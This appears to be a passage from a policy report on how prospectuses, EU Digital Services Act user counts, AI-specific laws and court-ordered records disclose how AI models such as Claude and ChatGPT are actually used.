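A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus describing its business and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October and took effect on 18 November, the day Anthropic (2026) announced the price of its shares. The prospectus contains several facts about customers that bear on downstream use.

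Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company's top five customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The index covers who a developer's five largest customers are but not their share of revenue. For anyone studying downstream use, that share is at least as useful as the names, because it shows that about three quarters of Anthropic's revenue came from other customers.

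Nearly half of the revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's usage studies don't cover other companies' clouds, so they may miss a very large share of Claude use. Revenue is only a rough guide to the size of that share, because cloud customers may pay more or less per query than others, and some may buy through a marketplace but send their queries directly to Anthropic. Even so, the revenue figure is better evidence of a real gap in a developer's knowledge than any no-access answer in the index, because Anthropic disclosed it to investors as a business risk and earned no points for doing so.

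Nolan also reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. On the first half's revenue of $16.3 billion, that would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. Anthropic's half-yearly ban counts, by contrast, don't show what share of its business the banned accounts represent.

Anthropic's estimate that customers it flagged accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue is easy to misread. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), the estimate includes customers who broke Anthropic's commercial terms, some of whom may have done nothing harmful. It also seems to count everything these customers paid, including for legitimate work, but it leaves out violators Anthropic never found. The company published the estimate because stricter enforcement could slow its growth,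 which matters to people buying shares. The estimate would also have been useful to the public a year earlier.

Press accounts differ on what another figure counts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes 11,900 enterprises that each bring Anthropic over $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) describes them as organisations and "prosumers", a marketing term for individuals who buy professional products. If the wider description is right, the figure does not count only businesses, although few individuals can be spending that much.

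Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so these figures are more trustworthy than answers that nobody audits. However, the cover page states that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, has not judged whether the document is accurate. A prospectus also focuses on what could affect the share price. The firm that sells the discharge-letter tool would be far too small a customer to do that, even if a hundred hospitals relied on the tool.

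OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare. OpenAI has delayed its share sale, probably until 2027, according to *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026). OpenAI had already filed by June 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), but companies can submit a draft to the SEC confidentially and publish it only shortly before they start marketing the shares.

### User numbers under EU law

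The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least once every six months. OpenAI has reported users of ChatGPT's web search function since 2024, although a chatbot is not obviously an online platform or a search engine.

| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
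|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Latest figure at designation in August 2026 | 159.1 million |

*ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (Southern, 2026) gives the last of these numbers, which equals about a third of the EU's population. OpenAI probably would not have published a six-month average for one function of one product in one region if the law had not required it. It had already published at least one such figure for Europe when it left the Stanford team's question about countries blank.

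The European Commission can designate a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for stricter duties. OpenAI's average for the six months to March 2025 was just below this threshold, but use was growing so fast that the number for March itself was almost certainly above it. The next average was far above it. The Commission announced ChatGPT's designation in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* on 31 August 2026, eleven months after that period ended, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. A legal duty can thus produce a usage figure long before a regulator acts on it.

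ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act will require OpenAI to disclose more. The Act requires very large services to publish their user numbers for each member state, which are close to the geographic statistics that the index covers. These services must also assess the risks they pose and pay for independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that researchers vetted by regulators will be able to request data from OpenAI to study such risks. Outside researchers could then choose their own questions, which they can rarely do in the studies that developers publish.

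Vermeulen and Lemoine add that search users are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU, since many conversations involve no web search. How far the new duties extend to the rest of the chatbot is unsettled. They are unlikely to cover the API, because a company that sends queries to a model from its own software is not using an online search engine. None of these figures will include the hospital that buys the letter-drafting tool.

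### What newer AI laws require

Laws specific to AI require less information about actual use than the Digital Services Act does. They mostly require information about what a model is for and what can go wrong, and much of it goes to officials.

| Law | Information related to use | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Intended tasks, acceptable use policy and methods of distribution | The EU's AI Office on request; a version goes to companies that build on the model |
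| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Intended uses and restrictions on use | The public |
| | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | The state |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, and the code includes a standard form for documenting a model. The form has entries for distribution channels and intended uses but none for the number of queries or users. Developers don't have to publish the completed form.

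The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a reason to ask developers for customer numbers. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk partly on the basis of its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users there, and the number of registered end users is another criterion. A developer may therefore have to count its European business customers for the Commission, but it doesn't have to publish the count.

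California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Both cover only the most powerful models. A developer can meet SB 53's requirement on use with the kind of document that companies already publish and that earns them high scores on the Stanford index. It must report mainly incidents connected with catastrophic harm, such as an event that kills more than 50 people. It would not have to report an error in a discharge letter that injured one patient. The AI Act might require a report if the injury was serious and the model was in the systemic-risk category, but the developer could report the error only if someone along the supply chain told it what had happened.

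### Records produced in court

Google's internal user numbers came out in court in April 2025, during the US government's antitrust case over its search business. A company slide put the Gemini app at 350 million monthly and 35 million daily users in March, so the average monthly user opened the app on only about three days that month. Google usually publicises the monthly figure, which makes the app look more central to people's lives than the daily figure does.

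Judges have also ordered developers to produce the conversations themselves. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They first asked for 120 million conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

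A random sample of that size could reveal a great deal about use. Something people do in one conversation in a million would appear about 20 times, though it would be far too rare to show up in Anthropic's country analysis. Music publishers suing Anthropic obtained a similar order for a sample of 5 million prompts and answers. These orders make it hard for either company to argue that a representative sample is impractical to compile.

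Privacy is a much better objection. OpenAI argued that nearly all of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case. Removing names also doesn't always hide who wrote a message about an illness or a divorce. The court responded by restricting access to the people working on the lawsuit, so the public learns only what the parties later cite in open court. A developer could answer the index's question on categories of use by disclosing far less than the plaintiffs received.

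The OpenAI sample also excludes business customers and the API, as do most of the company's other figures. It comes from consumer ChatGPT accounts between December 2022 and November 2024. The publishers' lawyers can read what millions of people typed into ChatGPT, but not how OpenAI's models are used in other companies' products, such as software that a supplier builds for a hospital.
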